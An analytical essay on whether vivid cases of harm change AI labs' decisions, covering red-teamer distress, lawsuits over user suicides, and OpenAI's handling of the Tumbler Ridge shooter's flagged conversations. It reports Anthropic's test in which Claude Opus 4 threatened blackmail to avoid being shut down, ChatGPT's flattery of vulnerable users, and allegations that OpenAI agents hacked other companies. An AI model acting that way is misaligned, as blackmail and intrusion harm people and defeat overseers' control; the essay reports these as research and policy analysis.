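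Red-teamers also often had little authority. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and on another the red team was four part-time interns. Even the testers rarely had particular victims in mind. Some only checked whether a model would produce any of several thousand banned words. When the researchers asked testers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and ranged from teenagers to "only consumers" of a shopping site.

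These results may not apply to the largest American labs, which have well-known specialist teams and more money for safety. Over half of the interviewees had less than a year of experience, and several were university researchers. But the problem of testing late, when changes are expensive, could arise at any company with a launch date.

### Distress and numbness

Red-teamers may see more harmful material than anyone else involved in building a model, so they are a good group to study for the side effects of vivid exposure. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming is in one way harder than moderating social media, because red-teamers have to imagine what a malicious person might want and then help to produce it, whereas moderators review what others have made. Some red-teamers feel guilty afterward, even though they know no real person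 was involved.

Pendse and colleagues compare this with a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman and showed signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker but still measurable when they communicated with her only by text. Distance therefore seems to matter even when the victim is simulated. A red-teamer who reads text all day may be less affected than one who looks at images, but is probably still affected.

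The most direct evidence comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 people in 2023 and interviewed 22. Participants moderated content, labeled data, or did red-teaming. Some reported intrusive thoughts, guilt and constant alertness to danger. One avoided films and podcasts that involved harm to children. *AURA* also found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

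Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, and participants typically rated their sleep between fair and good. People who spent more hours a week on harmful material slept somewhat worse (a correlation of about .36), but this could be partly because their jobs were more demanding in general. Only nine of the 67 participants had done any red-teaming, and they typically spent 15 hours a week on harmful material, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40. Pendse and colleagues note that the red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. So we know that the work harms some people, but we don't know how many.

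Numbness may matter even more for a lab's decisions. One survey participant reported feeling less empathy and compassion. Another had become hardened to harmful material and thought this could cloud one's judgment. If so, the people a lab relies on to recognize danger may get worse at it the longer they do the job. This would fit the evidence that people judge a wrong less harshly after seeing it repeatedly. On the other hand, experienced testers know where to look and may find more problems despite feeling less about each one, though none of these studies measured this.

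There is hardly any evidence about how many testers quit. One woman told Ren and colleagues that male coworkers who disliked testing for AI-generated pornography had moved to other work or left. She said managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, just over half of participants had been in their roles for at least two years, but the survey covered only current workers, so it can't show how many others found the job unbearable and left.

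Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' interviews offered testers no formal psychological support. Pendse and colleagues suggest remedies including regular discussions among testers, a mix of assignments, and breaks from distressing material. They also suggest telling red-teamers which safety features resulted from their work. Content moderators reported feeling most motivated when they learned that they had helped to save someone, but they seldom found out. Similarly, Grant's callers improved after they met a student who had benefited from their work. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of feedback on red-teamers, and it would work only at a lab that fixes the problems they find.

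### Demonstrations meant to alarm

Some researchers have turned their findings into demonstrations for people who don't test models themselves. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how the biochemist Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small black box onto the White House grounds to brief officials on how AI could help people make dangerous viruses. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that might cause a pandemic if assembled correctly. A chatbot had told him which ingredients he needed.

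The officials saw physical objects instead of reading about a risk, which made the danger vivid although there was no victim. But a box of ingredients doesn't show how likely it is that a terrorist could assemble them. Someone still has to estimate that, and a vivid demonstration can make an unlikely event seem probable.

Whatever effect the box had, attention in government did not last, and a memorable briefing is of little use once the people who remember it have left. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the White House had a biodefense team of as many as 30 people by the end of Joe Biden's presidency, but staff cuts early in Donald Trump's second term depleted its expertise. By August 2026 officials were trying to rebuild the country's defenses, partly because they feared that AI would make it easier to create deadly pathogens.

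Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment is the best-known demonstration by a lab. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails showed that a new model was about to replace Claude and that an engineer was having an affair. In most runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair if it was shut down. Fortune (2025) called the test "highly contrived" because the researchers had left the model only two real options, accepting the shutdown or trying blackmail. Anthropic later tested 16 models from several companies in various simulated scenarios and found similar misbehavior across them.

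A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, which studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The intended audience was therefore outside the lab, and the researchers who designed the scenario presumably already took the risk seriously.

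Fortune (2025) described alarmed headlines about the experiment and asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being equally open. It also reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any earlier model as a result of its safety tests. But those tests covered much more than blackmail, so we can't attribute the protections to this scenario.

Developers also had reasons to respond. The engineers in the Farsight study had cared most about problems with their own product, and Anthropic's later tests showed several companies how their own models could misbehave. Each company could then train its model to behave differently. However, an engineer could do that because of the test result alone, without being moved by the story of the affair. Developers could also easily dismiss the scenario as unrealistic, as some AI developers in earlier interviews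 dismissed predictions of an apocalypse.

In a later, contrasting case from April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. KEYT reported that Anthropic was giving early access only to select groups so they could assess the risk to their own systems. According to the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*, Anthropic and about 50 partners identified more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 in its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model.

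The newspaper also quoted a critic who considered the company's warnings pure hype, and a lab can gain publicity by describing its product as too dangerous to release. Anthropic replied that the limited release gave software makers time to repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. In this case, concern about a danger accompanied a real restriction on a launch. The danger involved no identifiable victim or personal story, but each flaw was in software that people used, and an engineer could check it and fix it.

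## Letters from users, bereaved families and lawsuits

After a launch, a lab can learn whom its model may have hurt from users who write to it and bereaved families who sue it. Product changes followed such cases at OpenAI and at Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters. But OpenAI had begun much of the work before the case of its best-known victim became public, and Character.AI made its most drastic change only after lawmakers pressured it. There is good evidence that these cases got the companies' attention, but much less that sympathy for the victims changed their decisions.

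### What OpenAI knew and when it acted

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar."

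OpenAI had few other ways to notice the problem, because its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress. The emails probably mattered more as information than as appeals for sympathy. Many of the writers seem to have been thrilled with ChatGPT, and Kwon said they reported behavior the company hadn't seen before.

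More general warnings had come years earlier. Krueger's tests in 2020 had produced dangerous advice about suicide. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, made threats and told a columnist that it loved him. OpenAI's staff discussed that year how such models might manipulate people.

The users in most danger may never write to a company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it about suicide. He died in April 2025. According to Fortune's (2025) report on his parents' lawsuit, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as related to self-harm. If they did this while he was alive, the company had a detailed record of one person in danger, but apparently no employee read it.

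| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Users email Altman about their extraordinary conversations | Leaders ask senior staff to look into it |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies; other users complain about ChatGPT's flattery | Withdraws the GPT-4o update |
| June 2025 | Heidecke gives his talk on vulnerable users | Colleagues offer to help |
| August 2025, before the lawsuit | OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion | Starts break reminders and releases GPT-5 |
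| August 26, 2025 | Adam's parents sue | Admits that safeguards can weaken in long conversations and promises parental controls |
| September 2025 | | Introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | The head of ChatGPT declares a "Code Orange" over competition | Updates GPT-5, publishes rates of distress and adds new safety tests |

Several of these measures can't have been a response to the lawsuit. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI announced the break reminders and said it was building tools to detect distress. More than 90 physicians had already helped it write guides for grading long conversations. OpenAI also set itself the test of whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. Employees have to picture a particular person to apply this test, but we don't know whether anyone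 has used it to make a decision.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. The company explained that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so now. The lawsuit, or news that it was coming, probably brought the announcement forward, but nobody could have designed everything in it in a day. A week later, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it had begun building features for families earlier that year. Outsiders can't check this claim, and OpenAI had an interest in making it, because otherwise it would seem to have acted only when sued.

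The model improved considerably after the lawsuit. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the earlier GPT-5's replies met OpenAI's guides 27% of the time, and the October version's met them 92% of the time. Scores rose from 50% to 97% for conversations about emotional reliance, but only from 77% to 91% for those about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI used the same guides to train and grade the model, so these scores may exaggerate the improvement.

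The largest gains were where the earlier model had scored worst, not in conversations about suicide. If Adam's death had decided where engineers put their effort, we might expect the largest gain to be in those conversations, so this looks more like engineers fixing low scores than responding to his death. The evidence is weak, though, because scores on suicide had less room to improve, and OpenAI estimated that replies in everyday use had improved by about 65% in both areas.

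Outside researchers also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. In October 2025, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems. But it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, the weakness OpenAI had admitted when the Raines sued. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced new tests that simulate long conversations, and said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify if they needed support. OpenAI had first raised the idea of a trusted contact six months earlier, on the day of the lawsuit.

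### When users want the old model back

The best evidence that personal stories increased anyone's effort at OpenAI is the offers of help Heidecke received after his talk in June, some from colleagues whose own relatives or friends had struggled. Fear of a lawsuit probably doesn't explain these offers, because they came two months before the Raines sued and helping him was not these colleagues' job. However, people who already cared were the most likely to approach him, and our only account of their reactions is what Heidecke told reporters.

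Four months later, the head of ChatGPT told all employees in the "Code Orange" message that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen." The message linked to the memo on increasing daily users. Adam's death had been public for less than two months. The victims' stories had clearly not made growth a secondary concern, although the company could pursue growth and safety at the same time and did release the safer update that month.

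Some users also complained that GPT-5 was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users would be able to choose its personality, and adults could soon have erotic conversations with it. A lab that listens to individual users will hear from many who want fewer restrictions, and they may outnumber the bereaved families.

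OpenAI was less sympathetic in court than on its blog. According to LexisNexis, the company told the court in November 2025 that Adam's use of ChatGPT involved "misuse" and "unauthorized use". OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) offered the family the company's deepest sympathies but said that the complaint had quoted his conversations selectively, and that OpenAI's court response included "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances. The Decoder reported that the family and its lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

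OpenAI is entitled to defend itself, and a full transcript could change how the case looks. But a lawsuit gives a company a financial reason to argue that the victim was partly responsible, and its employees may come to believe that argument. The company's lawyers may also discourage employees from discussing the case in writing, which could make it hard to talk about the victim at work even when everyone has read about the case in the newspapers.

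### Character.AI and Grok

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide on February 28, 2024. His mother sued the company on October 22, according to Dexerto's *AI company sued over teen’s death*. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reports that the company posted its condolences the next day, with a link to a list of new safety features.

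The company said it had invested significantly in trust and safety over the previous six months, according to Anderson (2024), in *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*. That would mean it began about two months after Sewell died and six months before his mother sued. We don't know whether anyone at the company had heard of his death when that work began.

Character.AI announced more protections for teenagers in December 2024, while facing further lawsuits (The Jordan Times, *Facing teen suicide suits, Character.AI rolls out safety measures*, 2024). Teenagers could still have open-ended chats with its characters for almost another year. On October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would end these chats for users under 18 by November 25. Fortune (2025) reported that it would first limit the chats to two hours a day and introduce a new system for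 checking users' ages.

By then the company faced other pressures besides one family's lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry in September into how chatbots affect children, and senators had introduced a bill in October to ban AI companions for minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to growing pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. Character.AI called it "the right thing to do" given the questions people had raised about teenagers and chatbots, according to The American Bazaar.

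Both motives may have been sincere, but Character.AI announced its new features a day after Sewell's mother sued, and took 13 months to stop minors from using its main product. Adding safety features costs a company little, while closing a service to some users loses it customers. Sympathy may be enough to get safety features added, but the timing suggests that Character.AI would not have barred minors without the threat of a law.

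The sexualized images that people made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, might seem harder to ignore, because a fake sexual image of a real person has an identified victim. Officials opened an inquiry into the spread of such images on January 14, 2026. Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI on January 23 demanding stronger action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

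More than a week after the inquiry began, most of the country's attorneys general still thought xAI had done too little. This suggests that visible victims were not enough. One reason could be that the person in the image is often not the customer, and the customer got what he asked for. But the attorneys general were demanding stronger action, which implies that xAI had already done something, and we can't tell from these dates whether the victims or the officials prompted it.

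### The lawsuits by December 2026

By September 4, 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to users or people around them, according to Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026). Thirty of these were new suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 on December 1, but included only the cases that one San Francisco judge is handling together.

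*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes further suits, filed over two days in October by eight states and five groups of private plaintiffs. Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

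The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. The states mainly argue that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful, which would violate their consumer protection laws. New Mexico won $942 million from Meta with a similar argument, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and 42 states are investigating OpenAI. Some of them sent it a subpoena in June, as it was preparing to go public, Fortune (2026) reported.

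OpenAI told the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections," including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August 2026, and that no system can be perfect. The states also accuse OpenAI of creating agents that hacked other companies. OpenAI said it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing comparable to a July incident in which an agent broke into another AI company (Altoona Mirror, *States sue AI giant OpenAI*, 2026). In the San Francisco cases, OpenAI argues that the strict rules on defective products don't apply because ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

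One of the San Francisco cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced many of its protections. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he asked whether he should kill himself. His father, Charbel Habib, said in a statement released by Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, that because the company may talk to children, "I can no longer talk to mine." If the allegations are true, the measures that followed Adam's death did not protect Mathias, though they may have protected others whom nobody can identify.

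### Was it the victim or the lawsuit?

A lawsuit like the Raines' identifies a particular victim to a company, but it also exposes the company to damages, attracts reporters and regulators, and reveals how the product failed. To tell these influences apart, we can ask when each would lead to a change and who would act first.

If labs respond mainly to vividness, we would expect people to act soon after they learn about a victim, even if the case is private and nobody can sue. Employees who read the story or knew the victim would probably act first and concentrate on similar harms. If labs respond mainly to liability, we would expect executives and lawyers to act when someone sues or a court rules against a similar company. They would probably prefer measures that would look good in court, while denying that the product caused the harm.

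If publicity causes safety changes, they should come within days of the headlines, even without a lawsuit. This happened in April 2025, when users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. If regulation causes them, they should come around the time of an inquiry or a proposed law and cover whole groups, such as everyone under 18. If new information causes them, they should come when engineers first learn of a failure, even from a statistic, and a tenth case of the same kind should have little effect, however sad it is.

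The scores below are rough judgments of how well each explanation fits the timing and what we know about who acted.

| What happened | Vividness | Liability | Publicity | Regulation | New information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders look into users' emails (March 2025) | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Colleagues offer to help Heidecke (June 2025) | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial |
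| OpenAI starts break reminders and builds detection tools (by August 4, 2025) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Strong |
| OpenAI announces and introduces parental controls (August and September 2025) | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| OpenAI updates GPT-5 and publishes rates (October 2025) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Character.AI announces safety features (October 2024) | Partial | Strong | Strong | Weak | Unclear |
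| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors (November 2025) | Weak | Strong | Partial | Strong | Weak |
| xAI responds too little for 35 attorneys general (January 2026) | Weak | Unclear | Weak | Unclear | Weak |

Vividness works best as an explanation where employees volunteered their own time, and worst where a company gave up part of its business. It may therefore affect attention and effort more than decisions and rules. This would match the experiments on callers and hospital staff, who did more of what their employers already wanted.

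The table probably understates the effect of vividness, because lawsuits and inquiries have public dates, while an engineer's reaction to a transcript usually isn't made public. If the Raines' complaint led someone at OpenAI to work all weekend on how the product handles long conversations, outsiders would see only that the company improved its product after being sued.

Liability can also influence a company before anyone sues it. By the time the Raines sued, a judge had allowed most of the claims against Character.AI to proceed and rejected its argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's lawyers could see that their company might be sued too, so the break reminders get a partial score for liability even though they came before the Raines' lawsuit.

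One of the October lawsuits would allow a better comparison because it centers on OpenAI's collection of children's data rather than on a death or breakdown. If it leads to changes as large as those after the Raines' suit, the threat of damages is probably enough to produce such changes. Researchers could also check whether rival chatbot companies with no publicly known victims added parental controls at the same time, as we would expect if liability and regulation were driving the changes. The most useful evidence would be internal records of when engineers began each fix and what they had been reading. The plaintiffs may obtain some of these records, since courts can order a company to hand over documents.

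### When a company starts counting

The most defensible effect of individual cases is that OpenAI started to measure the harm. In the spring of 2025, it was not searching conversations for signs of distress. In October it published estimates of how many users showed such signs, including the 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania, and by November it was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. It also expanded its standard tests for new models. Its existing tests for suicide and self-harm could show how a model replied, but not how many users were in danger.

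The emails were only one cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI pieced the problem together from the emails, users' online posts, the failed GPT-4o update and a study it had begun with MIT before the emails arrived. Still, emails like these can have a lasting effect, even after everyone who read them stops thinking about them, if they prompt a company to measure how common a problem is. A standard test applies to every later model, whoever is in charge. But OpenAI hasn't said that a poor result on the new tests would block a release.

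Measurement also has drawbacks. It reduces the people who wrote to Altman to a percentage again, and managers who see that percentage fall may conclude that the problem is solved. Altman relaxed ChatGPT's restrictions on the grounds that the company had dealt with the serious mental health issues. A company that counts mainly the harms people write about may also miss harms whose victims stay silent or don't know that AI was involved.

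The lawsuits could also discourage companies from measuring harm. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company that searches more conversations will find it harder to make that argument. The eight states also cite OpenAI's admissions about its agents as evidence against it, so its lawyers might conclude that it should investigate less and publish less. But the states' main complaint is that OpenAI called its product safe, and a company that had published its rates of harm would be better able to answer that complaint.

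## When staff see a danger and the organisation decides

An AI lab employee who reads something alarming can rarely act on it alone. Her company has rules about which cases are serious enough, how to pass them upward, and who decides. The person who decides also has to consider users' privacy and the company's growth. In June 2025, some OpenAI staff wanted to warn the police about a user who later killed eight people, but the company did not do so. At Ford in the 1970s and at Meta in 2021, people who had seen harm up close also got colleagues to discuss it, but this had little effect on what either company did.

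### From a flagged conversation to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation can now lead to a police report. Software scans conversations for signs that someone may be planning violence. When it flags one, a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding messages, and can dismiss it, ban the account or pass the case on. Staff investigate a small number of cases further, assessing the risk with structured criteria, and can consult mental health experts. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

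A case can stop at any of these steps even if it worries everyone who reads it. A conversation may frighten a reviewer who still agrees that it doesn't meet the criteria. If she thinks the criteria are wrong, she needs a way to tell someone who can override them. That person may see only a summary and so feel less alarmed than she does. He also has to answer for both mistaken and missed reports. Vivid evidence affects the outcome only if it changes how staff apply the criteria or reaches someone who can override them.

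### Tumbler Ridge

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) gave the first public account of the June 2025 decision, relying on people familiar with the matter and on the company. Over several days, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged her messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages signalled real violence to come and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but judged that her activity did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, the company's threshold for alerting police.

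On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. She had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public.

The employees who wanted to call the police had vivid evidence of danger, but they didn't know of anyone she had hurt or might attack. This seems to have been a serious obstacle under OpenAI's criteria. O'Leary (2026), writing to Canada's AI minister as OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that the company had made the criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. This suggests that the earlier criteria gave a lot of weight to such details. A teenager who wrote about shootings for days without naming a school could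 alarm the employees who read her messages and still not meet them.

Nobody can know whether a report would have saved anyone. British Columbia's government, which is suing OpenAI, asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). But local police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A call from OpenAI could have told them that she was now writing about shooting people, or it could have been filed with the earlier reports without changing what they did.

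### The same conversations, judged twice

In her February 26 letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today. Altman apologized to the town in a letter dated April 23, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).

This looks like a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes only one thing. The messages on the banned account were the same in February as in June. But by February eight people were dead, the public knew their names and ages, and OpenAI now said that the messages deserved a report. If nothing else had changed, this would be strong evidence that identified victims can alter a lab's standing rules, which the charity experiments could not test.

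But the company also had new information. In June, staff had to guess whether this user would turn to violence, and by February they knew that she had killed. Even if its staff had felt nothing for the victims, the company might have reconsidered its threshold after such a mistake.

Knowing the outcome also distorts people's sense of how clear the warning was. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about unfamiliar events and gave them an ending for each. People who were told an ending thought it had been more likely all along, even when it was false, and they were mostly unaware that it had influenced them. A federal judge ruled on December 3 that OpenAI could not keep all of Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed, so outsiders may soon read parts of them. They will judge the conversations knowing what she did, which the employees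 did not know in June.

Government pressure is another complication. Senior OpenAI staff met Canadian ministers on February 24. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, complained afterward that they had presented no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, reports that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened that the government would make changes if OpenAI didn't do so very quickly. O'Leary sent her letter two days after the meeting. The ministers had asked for at least one of the things it promised, a direct contact for Canadian police.

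Only 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago." If so, part of the change probably came before anyone died in Tumbler Ridge, although The Next Web's account implies that OpenAI lowered its threshold because of the shooting. The 2025 lawsuits over users' suicides could have prompted the earlier changes, or the employees who lost the argument in June could have kept pressing. O'Leary didn't date each change, and outsiders can't check whether this account would have met the new criteria.

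The public knows about the June debate only because a massacre followed. OpenAI's staff may have argued over many other frightening accounts whose owners never hurt anyone. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon asked Altman to have the company reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, and that Solomon said Altman had told him such work was already under way. The results would be more informative than this one case because they would show how many other users OpenAI would report to the police under the new criteria.

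Some employees' alarm did not lead to a phone call in June. Eight deaths, worldwide publicity and angry ministers together led to written commitments within 16 days, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the victims themselves contributed.

### Who overruled whom

The Journal's report didn't name the leaders who made the decision. In April 2026, seven families sued OpenAI. One complaint was filed on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with severe injuries. It alleges that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities and that the company's leaders rejected the advice (Michigan Public, 2026).

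The plaintiffs in the 30 lawsuits of September 2026 went further. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their claim that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the RCMP. They allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigators, and that its head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and Altman approved it.

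Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision. He said that the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that political and public relations considerations play no part in their work.

Neither side has proved its case. The plaintiffs make their allegation about Lehane "on information and belief," a legal phrase meaning they believe it without direct proof. British Columbia also claims that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team, but Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so its claim isn't independent confirmation. Kwon is in a position to know what happened, but his company is the defendant. In his quoted denial, he also doesn't say who did make the decision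 or whether it went against the investigators' advice.

The answer matters to anyone who hopes vivid evidence will change a lab's decisions. OpenAI already had employees who were alarmed. If the dozen employees disagreed and a manager sided with those who saw no imminent threat, then people drew different conclusions from the same disturbing messages, and more vivid messages might not have settled the matter. If trained investigators agreed and a public relations chief overruled them, the problem was who had the authority to decide.

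In another case, OpenAI allegedly kept a user's account open even after human reviewers had read his conversations and his victim had reported him. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman suing as Jane Doe says that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She alleges that human reviewers restored it the next day, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. She also says that when she reported him, OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. The police eventually arrested him, and he faced charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

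### The case against reporting more users

OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause. The Next Web presumes that executives were weighing the company's reputation and legal exposure, but it offers no evidence, and the privacy argument is serious whatever the company's motives.

Geist (2026) warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that innocent users could face police investigations or worse if companies report people too readily. The same standard would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, and so to almost everything people write. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, raised the question of how far the state should compel private companies to work on its behalf.

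An invented example shows why the threshold is hard to set. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts whose users describe gun violence, and ten of these users will attack someone. If a rule catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the police will receive about 508 names, of which 500 belong to harmless people. Many of the 500 would be novelists, gamers or unhappy teenagers. Some readers will accept about 60 needless visits for each dangerous person found, particularly if a visit means a polite conversation at the door, but ChatGPT also has users in countries where a visit from the police can be far more dangerous.

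Geist thinks we should judge OpenAI by whether it had a proper process and followed it, not by what happened later. This avoids hindsight bias, but a company can follow its process and still have set the wrong threshold for reporting users. Geist would also require AI companies to publish their criteria and the number of users they report each year. Readers could then see whether a lab reports more people after a shocking case, and whether the increase lasts once the news coverage fades.

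Safety measures can also drive users away. In a motion filed on December 7, OpenAI told a court that Van Rootselaar had disliked ChatGPT's newer, more cautious replies and had written that she would switch to another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). This is the company's account of one user. If it is right, a dashboard of daily users would have shown a successful safeguard as a small loss, and a dangerous user might have moved to a competitor.

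In the same motion, OpenAI argued that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person." California's Supreme Court established that duty in the 1970s, after a patient told his therapist he intended to kill a young woman and then killed her. A therapist has a stronger duty under the law when a patient threatens a particular person than when he talks vaguely about shooting people. OpenAI's older criteria also seemed to emphasize a target and may have had a similar effect.

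### The recall coordinator who voted no

At OpenAI, some of the people who felt alarmed lost the argument. Dennis Gioia, by contrast, had a vote, and he voted against the action he had proposed out of alarm. He described this in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992), an essay he wrote after becoming a professor of management.

Gioia joined Ford in 1972, straight from business school and hoping to make a large company behave better. By 1973 he was coordinating its recalls, about 100 of which were active. A few of the reports he received were about the Pinto, a small car that was catching fire when other cars hit it from behind at fairly low speeds.

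Gioia's office looked for a large number of similar failures or a part that had clearly caused them, and the Pinto file showed neither. Then he saw a burned Pinto at a depot where Ford kept wrecks. The sight revolted him, and he soon asked his department to consider a recall, even though the file still held little evidence. His colleagues discussed the usual criteria, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall. Ford did not recall the car until 1978, three years after Gioia left.

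Gioia didn't think he had knowingly left a deadly car on the road. He drove a Pinto himself and later sold it to his sister. He blames scripts, the mental outlines people use to know what usually happens in a familiar situation and what to do next. Most adults have a script for eating in a restaurant and can follow it while thinking about something else. A recall coordinator who reads about accidents every day needs one to get through the work. Following his script, Gioia looked at how often a part failed and why. The script had no step for asking whether leaving a car on the road was right, and he had learned from using it to put his feelings aside.

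The wreck interrupted this routine long enough for him to raise the case, so it changed his attention and effort. People at the meeting then considered the case in the usual way, which made the answer easy. An AI lab may get the same result if it shows its reviewers a disturbing case and then asks them only whether it meets the existing criteria.

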